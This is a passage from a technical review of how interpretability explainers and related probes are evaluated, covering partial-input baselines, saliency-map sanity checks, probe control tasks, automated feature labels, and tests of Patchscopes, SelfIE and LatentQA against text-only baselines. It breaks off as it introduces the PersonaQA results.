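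A test of explainers can have the same flaw. Suppose testers ask "Is the passenger annoyed?" and "Is the cook proud?" about vectors from texts on travel and cooking, and the right answer is "yes" exactly when the question fits the topic. If all four combinations are equally common, a baseline that sees only the question scores 50%, and so does one that sees only the vector. But an explainer that sees both can score 100% by extracting only the topic from the vector, without detecting annoyance or pride.

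### Swapping one part of the input

To find out whether a full model uses a part of its input, a tester has to run that model. The simplest test is to delete the part and see whether the output changes. But a model that has always received two sentences may behave oddly when it gets one, whether or not it normally uses the other. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, therefore replace the part with its counterpart from another example. Their Counterfactual Attentiveness Test has four steps:

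1. Run the model on complete examples and keep those for which it predicts a relation between the two parts, such as entailment or contradiction.
2. Replace one part, such as the premise, with the same part of a randomly chosen example.
3. Run the model again. Two unrelated sentences should be neutral, so the prediction should change.
4. Repeat with five replacements per example and report the share of predictions that change, called attentiveness.

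The test assumes that random replacements are unrelated. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped pairs from each of ten datasets by hand and found that the right answer had changed in 92% to 100% of them. They excluded SNLI, where the neutral label was right for only 70% of the pairs they checked. Its captions often mention "a man" or "a woman", and the dataset's convention is to treat both sentences as describing the same person.

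Attentiveness varied with the dataset. On RTE, a small inference dataset, models changed 97% to 100% of their predictions when the premise changed. On MultiNLI, the range was 47% to 82%. The model at 47% had an accuracy of only 60.9%, close to what hypothesis-only models achieve, and the others changed at least 64% of their predictions. In visual question answering, the model BLIP changed 65.1% of its answers when the image changed and 89.6% when the question changed. Elazar and colleagues write that the models are more attentive to images than to texts, but these results suggest the opposite.

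A high partial-input score did not reliably predict low attentiveness. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, a baseline without the original passage scored up to 98.5%, yet full models changed about 98% to 99% of their answers when the passage or question no longer matched. But the baseline had an advantage because Elazar and colleagues had inserted the right answer into the unrelated passage it received, and the answer may have been easy to spot there.

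A model can also become less attentive as its accuracy improves, so measuring accuracy alone can miss the decline. As GPT-3 received more worked examples in its prompt, its accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 53.7% to 77.4% while its attentiveness fell from 92.9% to 62.0%.

### Whether full models rely on the shortcut

Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that inference models do use the premise. They selected examples that a hypothesis-only or word-counting model already got right, since these were the most likely to contain artifacts, and rewrote each premise by hand so that the right label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise set in a green field. They changed the setting to the Sahara, so the premise now entailed the hypothesis. A model that had got the original right from the hypothesis alone would get the new version wrong.

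Half of the 600 edited examples came from SNLI and half from a related task. RoBERTa was right on about 73% of the edited SNLI examples and about 75% of the others. A word-counting model that also received the premise had an accuracy of only 16% on SNLI. RoBERTa's accuracy was lowest, at 42%, when an edit turned a neutral example into an entailment.

Elazar and colleagues concluded, less reassuringly, that reliance on the shortcut depends on the data and the model. The two studies share no dataset, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Models were also trained for two passes through the data in the earlier study and ten in the later one, and the two studies made different kinds of changes to the premise. The title of Srikanth and Rudinger's paper overstates even their own results, since the model failed on about a quarter of the edits. In the text, they say only that models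 overcome artifacts in many but not all cases.

The shortcut may not fully explain the low attentiveness on MultiNLI. Workers wrote the neutral hypotheses with the premise in front of them, so the training data contain few completely unrelated pairs. A model could use premises well and still not have learned to answer "neutral" when the two sentences have nothing in common. When Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs labeled "neutral" to T5-large's training data, its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7% and its accuracy stayed at 89.3%, which would fit either explanation. A high score is also ambiguous, because a model can do well on this test just by checking whether the two sentences share words.

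Swapped-vector tests of explainers have both problems. A question about an annoyed passenger makes little sense for a vector from a recipe, and an explainer may answer "yes" because its training included no such mismatches. If the answer changes, the explainer may be responding only to the new topic. Small edits like Srikanth and Rudinger's avoid this, as do the closely related texts that Lek and colleagues compare.

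### Image-and-text models with missing or wrong images

Newer benchmarks still contain many questions that models can answer without the image. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracies of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. But six open models scored between 1% and 10% without the image on the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026).

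Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading models from 2025 about images without supplying the images. The models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time on average, and most did so 90% to 100% of the time when given the extra instructions common in benchmark tests. On six benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy without the images.

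The percentage of accuracy a model keeps when part of its input is hidden includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score about 20%. Above that level, GPT-5.1 kept 23.8 of 41.5 points, or 57%.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It outperformed the leading image models on the held-out test and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. As with SNLI, this shows that a model can do well on the benchmark without the X-rays, but it doesn't show that the other models ignored them. GPT-5.1 was less accurate when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. A tester who asks for a guess may therefore underestimate how well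 a model can answer from the question alone.

To clean a benchmark, Asadi and colleagues remove every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 77% of MicroVQA. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, so the method also discards many questions that do require the image. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions when given the images. A model that gave the same answers with and without images would score zero on those questions, and random guessing would score about 20%.

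Deleting an image has the same drawback as deleting a premise. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compared the image-and-text model LLaVA with Vicuna, the language model inside it, on text-only questions. LLaVA did worse, so a model without its image doesn't simply fall back on its language abilities.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared blank images with real but wrong ones. Across ten models, 45% to 88% of responses treated the blank or wrong image as if it supported the question. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate was 74% with blank images, 38% with wrong images from the same field (such as another chest X-ray), and 24% with images from a different field. Testers using only blank images would have greatly overestimated how often this model overlooks a wrong image. The rates are probably too high overall, because the automatic judge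 flagged more responses than human reviewers did.

A model can also use an image at first and stop using it later. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models reason about one image, then replaced it with a similar one that had a different answer and added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again". The largest Qwen3-VL reasoning model scored 88.8% when it saw only the second image, but 34.1% after the swap. It scored 85.4% when the user asked it to look again in a new message. The model could read the new image but mostly continued from its own earlier text. The same could happen in a long explanation, which is another reason to measure how much each word depends on the input.

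Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem partly to training. They prove that ignoring the image raises a model's training loss only slightly if the question already predicts the answer, and the same holds for an explainer that ignores its vectors. They also found that training on matching images can make the problem worse. After Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained only on such examples, the share of blank or wrong images it treated as valid rose from 45% to 96%. Adding blank images with the instruction to decline cut the rate to zero for blank images but left it at 92% for wrong ones. Training with both blank and wrong images lowered the overall rate to 6%, but the model also declined to answer 22% of the questions with valid images. An explainer trained only on matching questions and vectors may likewise never learn to decline.

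## 2018 to 2025: sanity checks that randomize the model, the labels or the explanation

If an explanation method ignores the model it is supposed to explain, replacing the model's learned weights with random numbers will not change the method's output. In 2018, researchers used this idea to test saliency maps, which explain image classifiers. Others later tested tools for reading language models with random labels, and then with random networks. These tests are easy to run, but critics found that a method can do badly on them without ignoring the model, and that pure noise can do well.

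### Saliency maps and random weights

A saliency map shows how much each pixel of an image contributed to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If S(x) is the classifier's score for "bird" on the image x, the map's value at pixel i is ∂S/∂x_i, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes. Gradient × input multiplies this rate by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients does the same after averaging the rate over several dimmed copies of the image. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, which gives cleaner maps. GradCAM makes a coarse map from a late layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from Guided Backpropagation. Nobody knows the correct map for a real photograph, so people often judged these methods by whether the maps looked sensible.

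Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests. The first randomizes the weights:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue downwards, layer by layer, until every weight is random.
4. Measure how similar each map is to the original.

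They also randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact. For the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, because the shuffled labels have nothing to do with the pictures. A map that explains what a network learned about digits should therefore look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

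The gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on how one looked at the maps. The outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values was soon unrelated to the original.

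Maps that fail the sanity checks can look right because they trace edges. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. But the sharpest edges in a photograph of a bird often belong to the bird, so a viewer who knows that the classifier labeled the image "bird" will see the outline as the reason. Adebayo and colleagues show how an untrained network can produce such outlines, using a one-layer network that applies the same 3 × 3 filter everywhere, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine filter positions around it gave a positive result. In an even patch of sky, this pattern is the same at every pixel, so the map is flat there. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter is random. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the image, so even random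 gradients give a noisy copy of the image.

### Objections to the tests

The dispute began with an earlier short paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, replied that its result for integrated gradients arose because the group had ignored the signs of the values and counted pixels to which the method gives zero by design. When they corrected both, the maps of the trained and random networks were uncorrelated. The longer paper therefore gives correlations with and without signs, which is why its result for integrated gradients is mixed.

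Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared the weight test with a different one, in which they blurred the regions a map marked as most important and measured how far the classifier's score fell. Guided Backpropagation did clearly better than the gradient on this test, the reverse of its ranking under randomization. They trace the conflict partly to the similarity measure. A common measure, SSIM, compares two maps A and B patch by patch and includes the factor

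(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero too. A method that returned fresh random numbers for every network would thus get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage over smoother maps.

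The order of randomization also matters. If a network's lower layers don't respond to the water around a fish, no set of upper layers can make the output depend on the water, so a faithful map leaves the water blank both before and after the upper layers are randomized. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. If a unit receives equally many strong and weak signals, and the strong ones are at least ten times larger, then by Binder and colleagues' formula the weak ones together have only about a 3% chance of contributing more than the strong ones under random weights. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. The output is then roughly A(x;θ) + B(x), where only A depends on the randomized weights θ, and a faithful map should keep the part that explains B.

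Binder and colleagues still accept that an explanation should change when the model does. They recommend using the test only to check whether the map changes, not to rank methods that pass. Their argument about lower layers doesn't cover the last step of the original test, where every weight is random and Adebayo and colleagues still saw no change in Guided Backpropagation's maps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) offers a different explanation for that failure. Each image in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, shows one digit on an empty background. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the correct map for an untrained network may do so too, because there is nothing else in the image to respond to. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined an object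 that determined the label, such as an espresso, with an irrelevant object, such as a baboon. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso with the trained network and both objects with the untrained one. The gradient did the same, so both methods passed.

This shows that Guided Backpropagation does not always ignore the model. The result doesn't help someone debugging a classifier of ordinary photographs, where the map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

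### The revised tests of 2023 and 2024

Hedström, Weber and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, a 2023 workshop paper, proposed two repairs, which Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested more fully. The smooth version reduces noise by averaging the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of each image, and it randomizes from the bottom layer upwards. The efficient version drops the comparison between maps. It randomizes the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

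score = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the original map, ê is the map for the random network, and ξ is the entropy of a map's binned values. The reasoning is that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful map should become more disordered.

Smoothing only slightly narrowed the largest SSIM gap between methods, from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Under the efficient version, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient, reversing the 2018 result. But no method was best across all tasks, and in some settings a map of random numbers ranked above established methods such as GradCAM. The efficient version can miss changes, because a map could change completely and still be exactly as complex as before.

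Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are, on a scale where 1 means that a test is unaffected by trivial changes to the images or the network and always responds to severe ones. Across 16 combinations of task and methods, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69. Each revised version scored higher in 12 of the 16, often by a small margin, and none exceeded 0.74. All the saliency methods gave at least slightly different results when the network was randomized, so they all passed if any change counts as a pass.

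The test's result can depend on whether one layer or several are randomized. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied the test to a method that explains why a model treats two inputs as similar. Randomizing one particular layer alone produced a map that had a 0.92 correlation with the original. When layers were randomized cumulatively, in either direction, no correlation was above 0.30.

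*Unifying VXAI*, a 2025 review of ways to evaluate explanations from the German AI research centre DFKI, lists natural-language explanations among those the weight test could cover, given a suitable measure of similarity. It also describes a variant that leaves the weights alone and inserts a random activation at one layer, which is close to a swapped-vector test. Binder and colleagues' point about noise applies to both tests, because an explainer that samples its words at random can write a different text even when nothing has changed.

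### Control tasks for probes

Researchers often check whether an activation contains some property by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activation. A high accuracy is ambiguous, because the probe may have found the property in the activation or learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separate the two with labels that have no linguistic meaning. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". For the control task, they draw a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and use it wherever the word occurs. "Run" might always get tag 17, whether it is a noun or a verb. The probe can only succeed by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They define

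selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and measured it for probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 intermediate numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

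The four probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned the random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. In a harder task, the probe has to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. The random version attaches a word to itself or to the first or last word of the sentence. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the random one, a selectivity of −0.7. Dropout, which is commonly used to discourage memorization by switching off random units during training, did not reliably help.

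Selectivity also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a network with the same kind of architecture and random weights, but the selectivities were 31.4 and 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the untrained network mostly passes on which word it received. Knowing the word is often enough to guess its part of speech, and it also makes random tags easy to memorize.

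That explanation points to a weakness of the measure, because a control task is meant to show what a probe can learn by itself, yet the probe needs the activation to recognize the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem with a method that uses a language model as the probe. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how many bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. Memorized labels take many bits, so the measure penalizes memorization without requiring researchers to tune the size of the probe.

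Hewitt and Liang's rule that a word always keeps its random tag is easy to omit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes control tasks as random labels assigned to inputs. If every example gets its own random label, nothing a probe memorizes in training helps on new examples, so any probe scores at chance and selectivity is just accuracy on the real task minus the guessing rate. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which shuffled labels between whole sequences, the control probes scored between 0.498 and 0.502 on a task where guessing gives 0.5. Such a control can reveal a leak between training and test data, but it doesn't measure how much a probe can memorize. The difference between the two kinds of control matters more for explainers, because they are full language models and can memorize far more than a probe with 1,000 hidden units.

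### Written labels for features

A probe looks for a property that a researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each one stands for a single concept. One autoencoder can have over 100,000 features, so language models write the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, do this as follows:

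1. They run the target model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
2. They show a language model 40 short excerpts in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked.
3. The language model writes a label, such as "Third-person singular feminine pronouns".
4. Another model receives the label with a mix of excerpts and has to work out where the feature is active.

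The last step has several versions. In simulation, the older method, the scoring model predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. In detection, the model predicts which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Fuzzing scores correlated best with human ratings of 81 labels (rank correlation 0.69). A label's scores can differ sharply between versions. "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 in fuzzing and 0.43 in detection, because it described the right kind of word but not the kind of text in which the feature activates.

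To find out what a worthless label would score, Paulo and colleagues gave features randomly assigned labels. They also labelled the features of an autoencoder with random weights. The median scores were:

| Labels | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Own labels, trained autoencoder | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Labels assigned at random | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Own labels, random autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Shuffling labels across features keeps their style and vocabulary and breaks only the match between label and feature. The difference of 0.25 in fuzzing therefore comes from that match, since a vague label that fits every feature would score the same after shuffling. The baseline does not measure how precise the labels are. Paulo and colleagues point out that a randomly chosen inactive excerpt seldom contains the word on which a feature is active. If a feature responds to "return" only in sentences about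 tax, the label "the word 'return'" will still separate almost all active excerpts from inactive ones.

### Trained and random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, left the autoencoder's training intact and randomized the language model underneath it. They used language models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the activations of five versions of each:

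- the ordinary trained model
- a model with all weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept
- the model as it was before its first training step
- as a control, the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time it occurred.

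The language model Llama 3.1 70B then labelled and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. The score was the AUROC (area under the curve) for fuzzing, which is the chance that the scoring model ranks a correctly marked excerpt above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, scores for the trained model and the random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. On the smallest model tested, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations followed a similar pattern, with the random versions closer to the trained model than to the control.

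Heap and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons that favoured trained models over random ones. In a 2023 study, label scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer transformers. In a 2024 study, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues' own results for small models agree with the 2023 study. They suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts need not be rare, whereas most words and topics are absent from most texts.

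The result may mean that the scores are too weak to detect differences between the features. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this when they measured the entropy of each feature's activity, or how widely it was spread over different tokens. A feature active only on "return" has an entropy of zero bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has three. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise. The fuzzing scores didn't reflect this difference because a label for a single word is easy to write and score.

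The other reading is that random networks pass on real structure from the text. Suppose that an input vector x is a mixture of a few active concepts, x = Dz + noise, where z is a list with mostly zeros and D turns the list into a vector. A random layer W that only multiplies gives

Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

Multiplying by random weights changes the directions that represent concepts, but the same few concepts stay active, so an autoencoder can still find them. Real layers also contain other steps, and in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random networks with these steps could make their inputs look even sparser. They don't determine how much of the effect comes from preserving structure and how much from adding it. In the control, where a word no longer had a fixed embedding, scores fell to about chance even though the rest of the network was trained. This suggests that the words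 themselves are essential.

These readings are compatible. "The word 'return'" can be a correct label for a feature of a random network, much as highlighting the only digit in a picture can be a correct saliency map for one, but the label's score is not evidence that the network learned something. Paulo and colleagues' random autoencoder scored close to chance, so the scores do depend on finding real structure in the activations, but they don't distinguish structure the model computed from structure already in its input. An explainer that recovers the source text has the same limitation. It might describe a random target model's activations quite accurately, and a swapped-vector test would confirm that it used them.

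Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores don't prove that autoencoders learn something from trained models, which is a narrower claim than their title. They don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from them. They tested one family of models on one collection of text, and they recommend running a random network as a routine baseline.

A control can also target a specific shortcut that a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer. Inserting activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled the success labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still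 beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. For feature labels, the corresponding control would compare active and inactive uses of the same word, so a label such as "the word 'return'" would score no better than chance.

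## 2024 to 2025: language models that describe activations, tested against the text alone

Language models that label features read only excerpts of text. In early 2024, two research groups put activations directly into a language model and had the model describe them. Later that year, a third group trained a model to do this. All three groups reported encouraging scores. Li and colleagues then found that a model given only the source text scored as well as the trained explainer, and they built tests whose answers are not in the source text.

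### Patchscopes and SelfIE

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, move an activation from one run of a language model into another:

1. They run the target model on a source text and record the activation of one token, such as "States" in a sentence about the United States.
2. They write a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "The largest city in x".
3. They run the explainer on the second prompt and, at a chosen layer, replace the placeholder's activation with the recorded one.
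4. The explainer continues the text.

The explainer is usually the target model itself, and the method needs no training. The explainer can't see the source text, so information about that text can reach it only through the activation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the explainer's remaining layers can add information of their own. For example, the activation might identify only the United States, and the explainer might supply "New York City" from its training.

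A different prompt makes the explainer describe the person or thing the activation represents. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the explainer described the last token's activation as "Country in the United Kingdom" at the first two layers, as a royal title at the fourth and as Diana herself at the sixth. The source text was the same at every layer, so the text alone could not have revealed this sequence. The sequence appears to show how far the target model had combined the words of the name at each layer, which is the kind of fact explainers are meant to reveal.

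Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, use a similar method, also without training. They put the activation where a user's message would normally stand and start the model's reply with an offer to summarize that message. They noticed that the model often kept writing after it had described the activation. If an explanation reads "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have contained only "Mount Everest". They therefore give each word e_i of the explanation a relevancy score:

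relevancy(i) = p(e_i | prompt, e_<i, v) − p(e_i | prompt, e_<i)

The first probability comes from a run with the activation v in place, and the second from a run with the ordinary placeholder. Their difference is an early word-by-word test of dependence on the vector. Subtracting probabilities gives little weight to rare words. A name whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.05 scores only 0.049, although it has become 50 times as likely, while a common word that rises from 0.5 to 0.9 scores 0.4.

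Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on descriptions of simple game worlds. The explainer has to choose which of two states an object is in after a series of actions, such as whether a chest is open or closed. It chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. They describe this as recovering 60% to 80% of the information about the object's state, but random guessing would be right half the time. If both states are equally common and both kinds of error equally likely, 60% accuracy corresponds to 0.03 bits of information out of a possible 1, and 80% to 0.28 bits.

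The paper also reports example explanations. In one, the model appears to infer urgency from a row of exclamation marks in the prompt. Someone who read only the prompt might well have suggested the same thing.

### One correct answer among many

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared Patchscopes with linear probes on 12 kinds of facts, using the language model GPT-J. Patchscopes did significantly better on six and significantly worse on one. It correctly named a company's chief executive 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the probe, and a country's currency 51.0% of the time, compared with 17.7%.

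The scoring rule favoured Patchscopes. The probe made one prediction per activation, while the explainer received the same activation at each of its layers, generated up to 20 tokens each time, and was scored correct if any output contained the answer. If each of the outputs from GPT-J's 28 layers had an independent 1% chance of containing the answer by luck, at least one would contain it about 25% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁸). Outputs for the same activation are probably similar, which would make the real advantage smaller, but measuring it would require a control with the same number of attempts.

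The probes also had little training data. Half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, and a probe can't predict the name of a chief executive who isn't in its training data.

The choice of questions also affects what a high score shows. Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-J itself produced when given the question in ordinary words. GPT-J was also the explainer, so it could answer every question once it had identified the country or company the question was about. A high score therefore shows that the activation identifies the subject, but not that it contains the currency or the chief executive's name.

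### LatentQA

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) train the explainer to answer open-ended questions about activations, rather than relying on an untrained model to interpret inserted activations. They call the task LatentQA and the training method Latent Interpretation Tuning. A commercial language model writes control prompts, which might give the target model a goal or a persona, and writes questions and answers about each prompt. The target model processes a control prompt, and the explainer learns to answer the questions from the resulting activations.

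An explainer could do well in this training by reading the words of the control prompt from the prompt's activations. Pan and colleagues therefore mask those activations, so the explainer has to rely on the activations of the text that follows. This makes the shortcut harder but may not remove it, because the activations of later tokens can still carry information about earlier words.

Pan and colleagues compare their method to visual instruction tuning, which trains a model on questions and answers about images. Models trained on images and questions often answer from the question alone, which suggests that Pan and colleagues' method could have a similar problem.

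Training fixes one weakness of Patchscopes, whose explainer has never learned to interpret activations in its prompt. How well the learned skill carries over to other activations and questions is an open problem, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Li and colleagues ran the released LatentQA code with minimal changes and got results consistent with the original ones, but *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failure to reproduce LatentQA from the released code and trained model.

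That paper used untrained patching instead, and the results depended heavily on the prompt. When prompted for the topic of a document, the explainer described the document as empty. When the prompt introduced a scientific abstract for it to continue, the output contained some information about the topic, but 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition.

### A text-only model with the same score

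Li and colleagues published their study in September 2025 and revised it for ICML 2026, where it appeared as *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They began with six of the tasks from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, such as naming a country's currency or an athlete's sport. In one example, the source text is a fragment about the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the prompt is "The official currency of x".

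As a text-only baseline, Llama 3.1 8B received the source text and the prompt but no activations. Its accuracy averaged 0.64, the same as the explainer trained with LatentQA. Patchscopes averaged 0.38, even though it again got credit if any of its many outputs was right. When Li and colleagues reran Patchscopes with the jobs in a different order, its average rose to 0.49, so small differences between Patchscopes scores mean little. The baseline was at a disadvantage because answers had to appear within the first 20 tokens, and chat models often take longer to give one.

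As with other partial-input baselines, the tie doesn't show that the trained explainer ignored its activations, which were its only source of information about the text. One explainer might extract the target's own answer from the activations, while another might extract only the words "New Zealand" and fill in the currency from its own knowledge. Both can score 0.64, so this benchmark can't show whether an explanation contains privileged information.

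A better comparison gives the text-only model everything a user could see and tests for something hidden. Pan and colleagues designed one such test, in which the target model held a dialogue under a hidden system prompt. The explainer had to infer the prompt's instructions from the target's activations, while GPT-4 had to infer them from the dialogue. An explainer could still succeed by recovering the words of the hidden prompt. That would be useful to an auditor, but it would reveal only another part of the target's input.

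Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also lowered average accuracy, by 0.044 for the trained explainer and 0.014 for Patchscopes, and by much more on some tasks. Li and colleagues also added wrong suggestions to the prompt. For the New Zealand coin, the trained explainer answered shekel when they wrote that the currency must be the shekel, but correctly answered New Zealand dollar when they tentatively suggested the forint.

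### Recovering the source text first

Li and colleagues tested how well an explainer could do by text inversion alone. They trained one model to reproduce the source text from activations, then gave the recovered text to a second model that had no access to the activations. Because the first model learned only to reproduce the text, it was unlikely to pass on anything else about the target.

With the activations of all tokens at one layer, the recovered text was almost perfect. Its BLEU score, which measures the overlap in word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, was above 95. For Ministral, the other 8-billion-parameter model in the study, the accuracies were:

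| Task | Trained explainer | Ordinary Ministral reading the recovered text |
|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Food's country of origin | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Star's constellation | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The two-step method did significantly better on sports and constellations and significantly worse on athletes' positions.

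A single activation preserves much less of the text. In the recovered text, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", and a release date of May 2, 2003 became September 23, 2003. The best BLEU score was only 13. The recovered text still led to the right answer in 22% of cases for Ministral. Patchscopes scored 27% when any of its outputs could count, and 9% with only one source layer and one insertion layer.

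This experiment adds little to the text-only baseline when it uses all the activations, because the second model then reads nearly the original text. It shows that the activations contain enough for an explainer to answer in this way, but not that the explainers actually do so, since an explainer that read the target's own answer from the activations could get the same scores. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* later suggested that text inversion might explain many apparent successes of activation oracles.

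### PersonaQA

To separate these possibilities, a test needs facts that the target model knows and the source text does not reveal. Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country, a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They generated 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person and trained the target model on them. This dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions:

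| Version | Example person | Country | Favourite sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mohammad Aziz | Pakistan | Cricket |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz | France | Skiing |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna | Veloria | Zephyrball |

In the original version, the facts fit common associations with the name. The shuffled version reassigns the facts among the people, and the fantasy version uses invented names and answers. In each test, the target model reads only "My name is Mohammad Aziz" or the equivalent, and the explainer must complete a prompt such as "The country of origin for x".

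On the original version, the trained explainer named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for a text-only model. On the fantasy version, both the trained explainer and Patchscopes scored zero for all six attributes, so the 72% result may not show that the explainer had read what the target learned.

The shuffled version gives more information about where the answers came from. Li and colleagues compared the explanations with the shuffled facts that the target had learned, and also with the original facts, which it had not. For the trained explainer, the results were:

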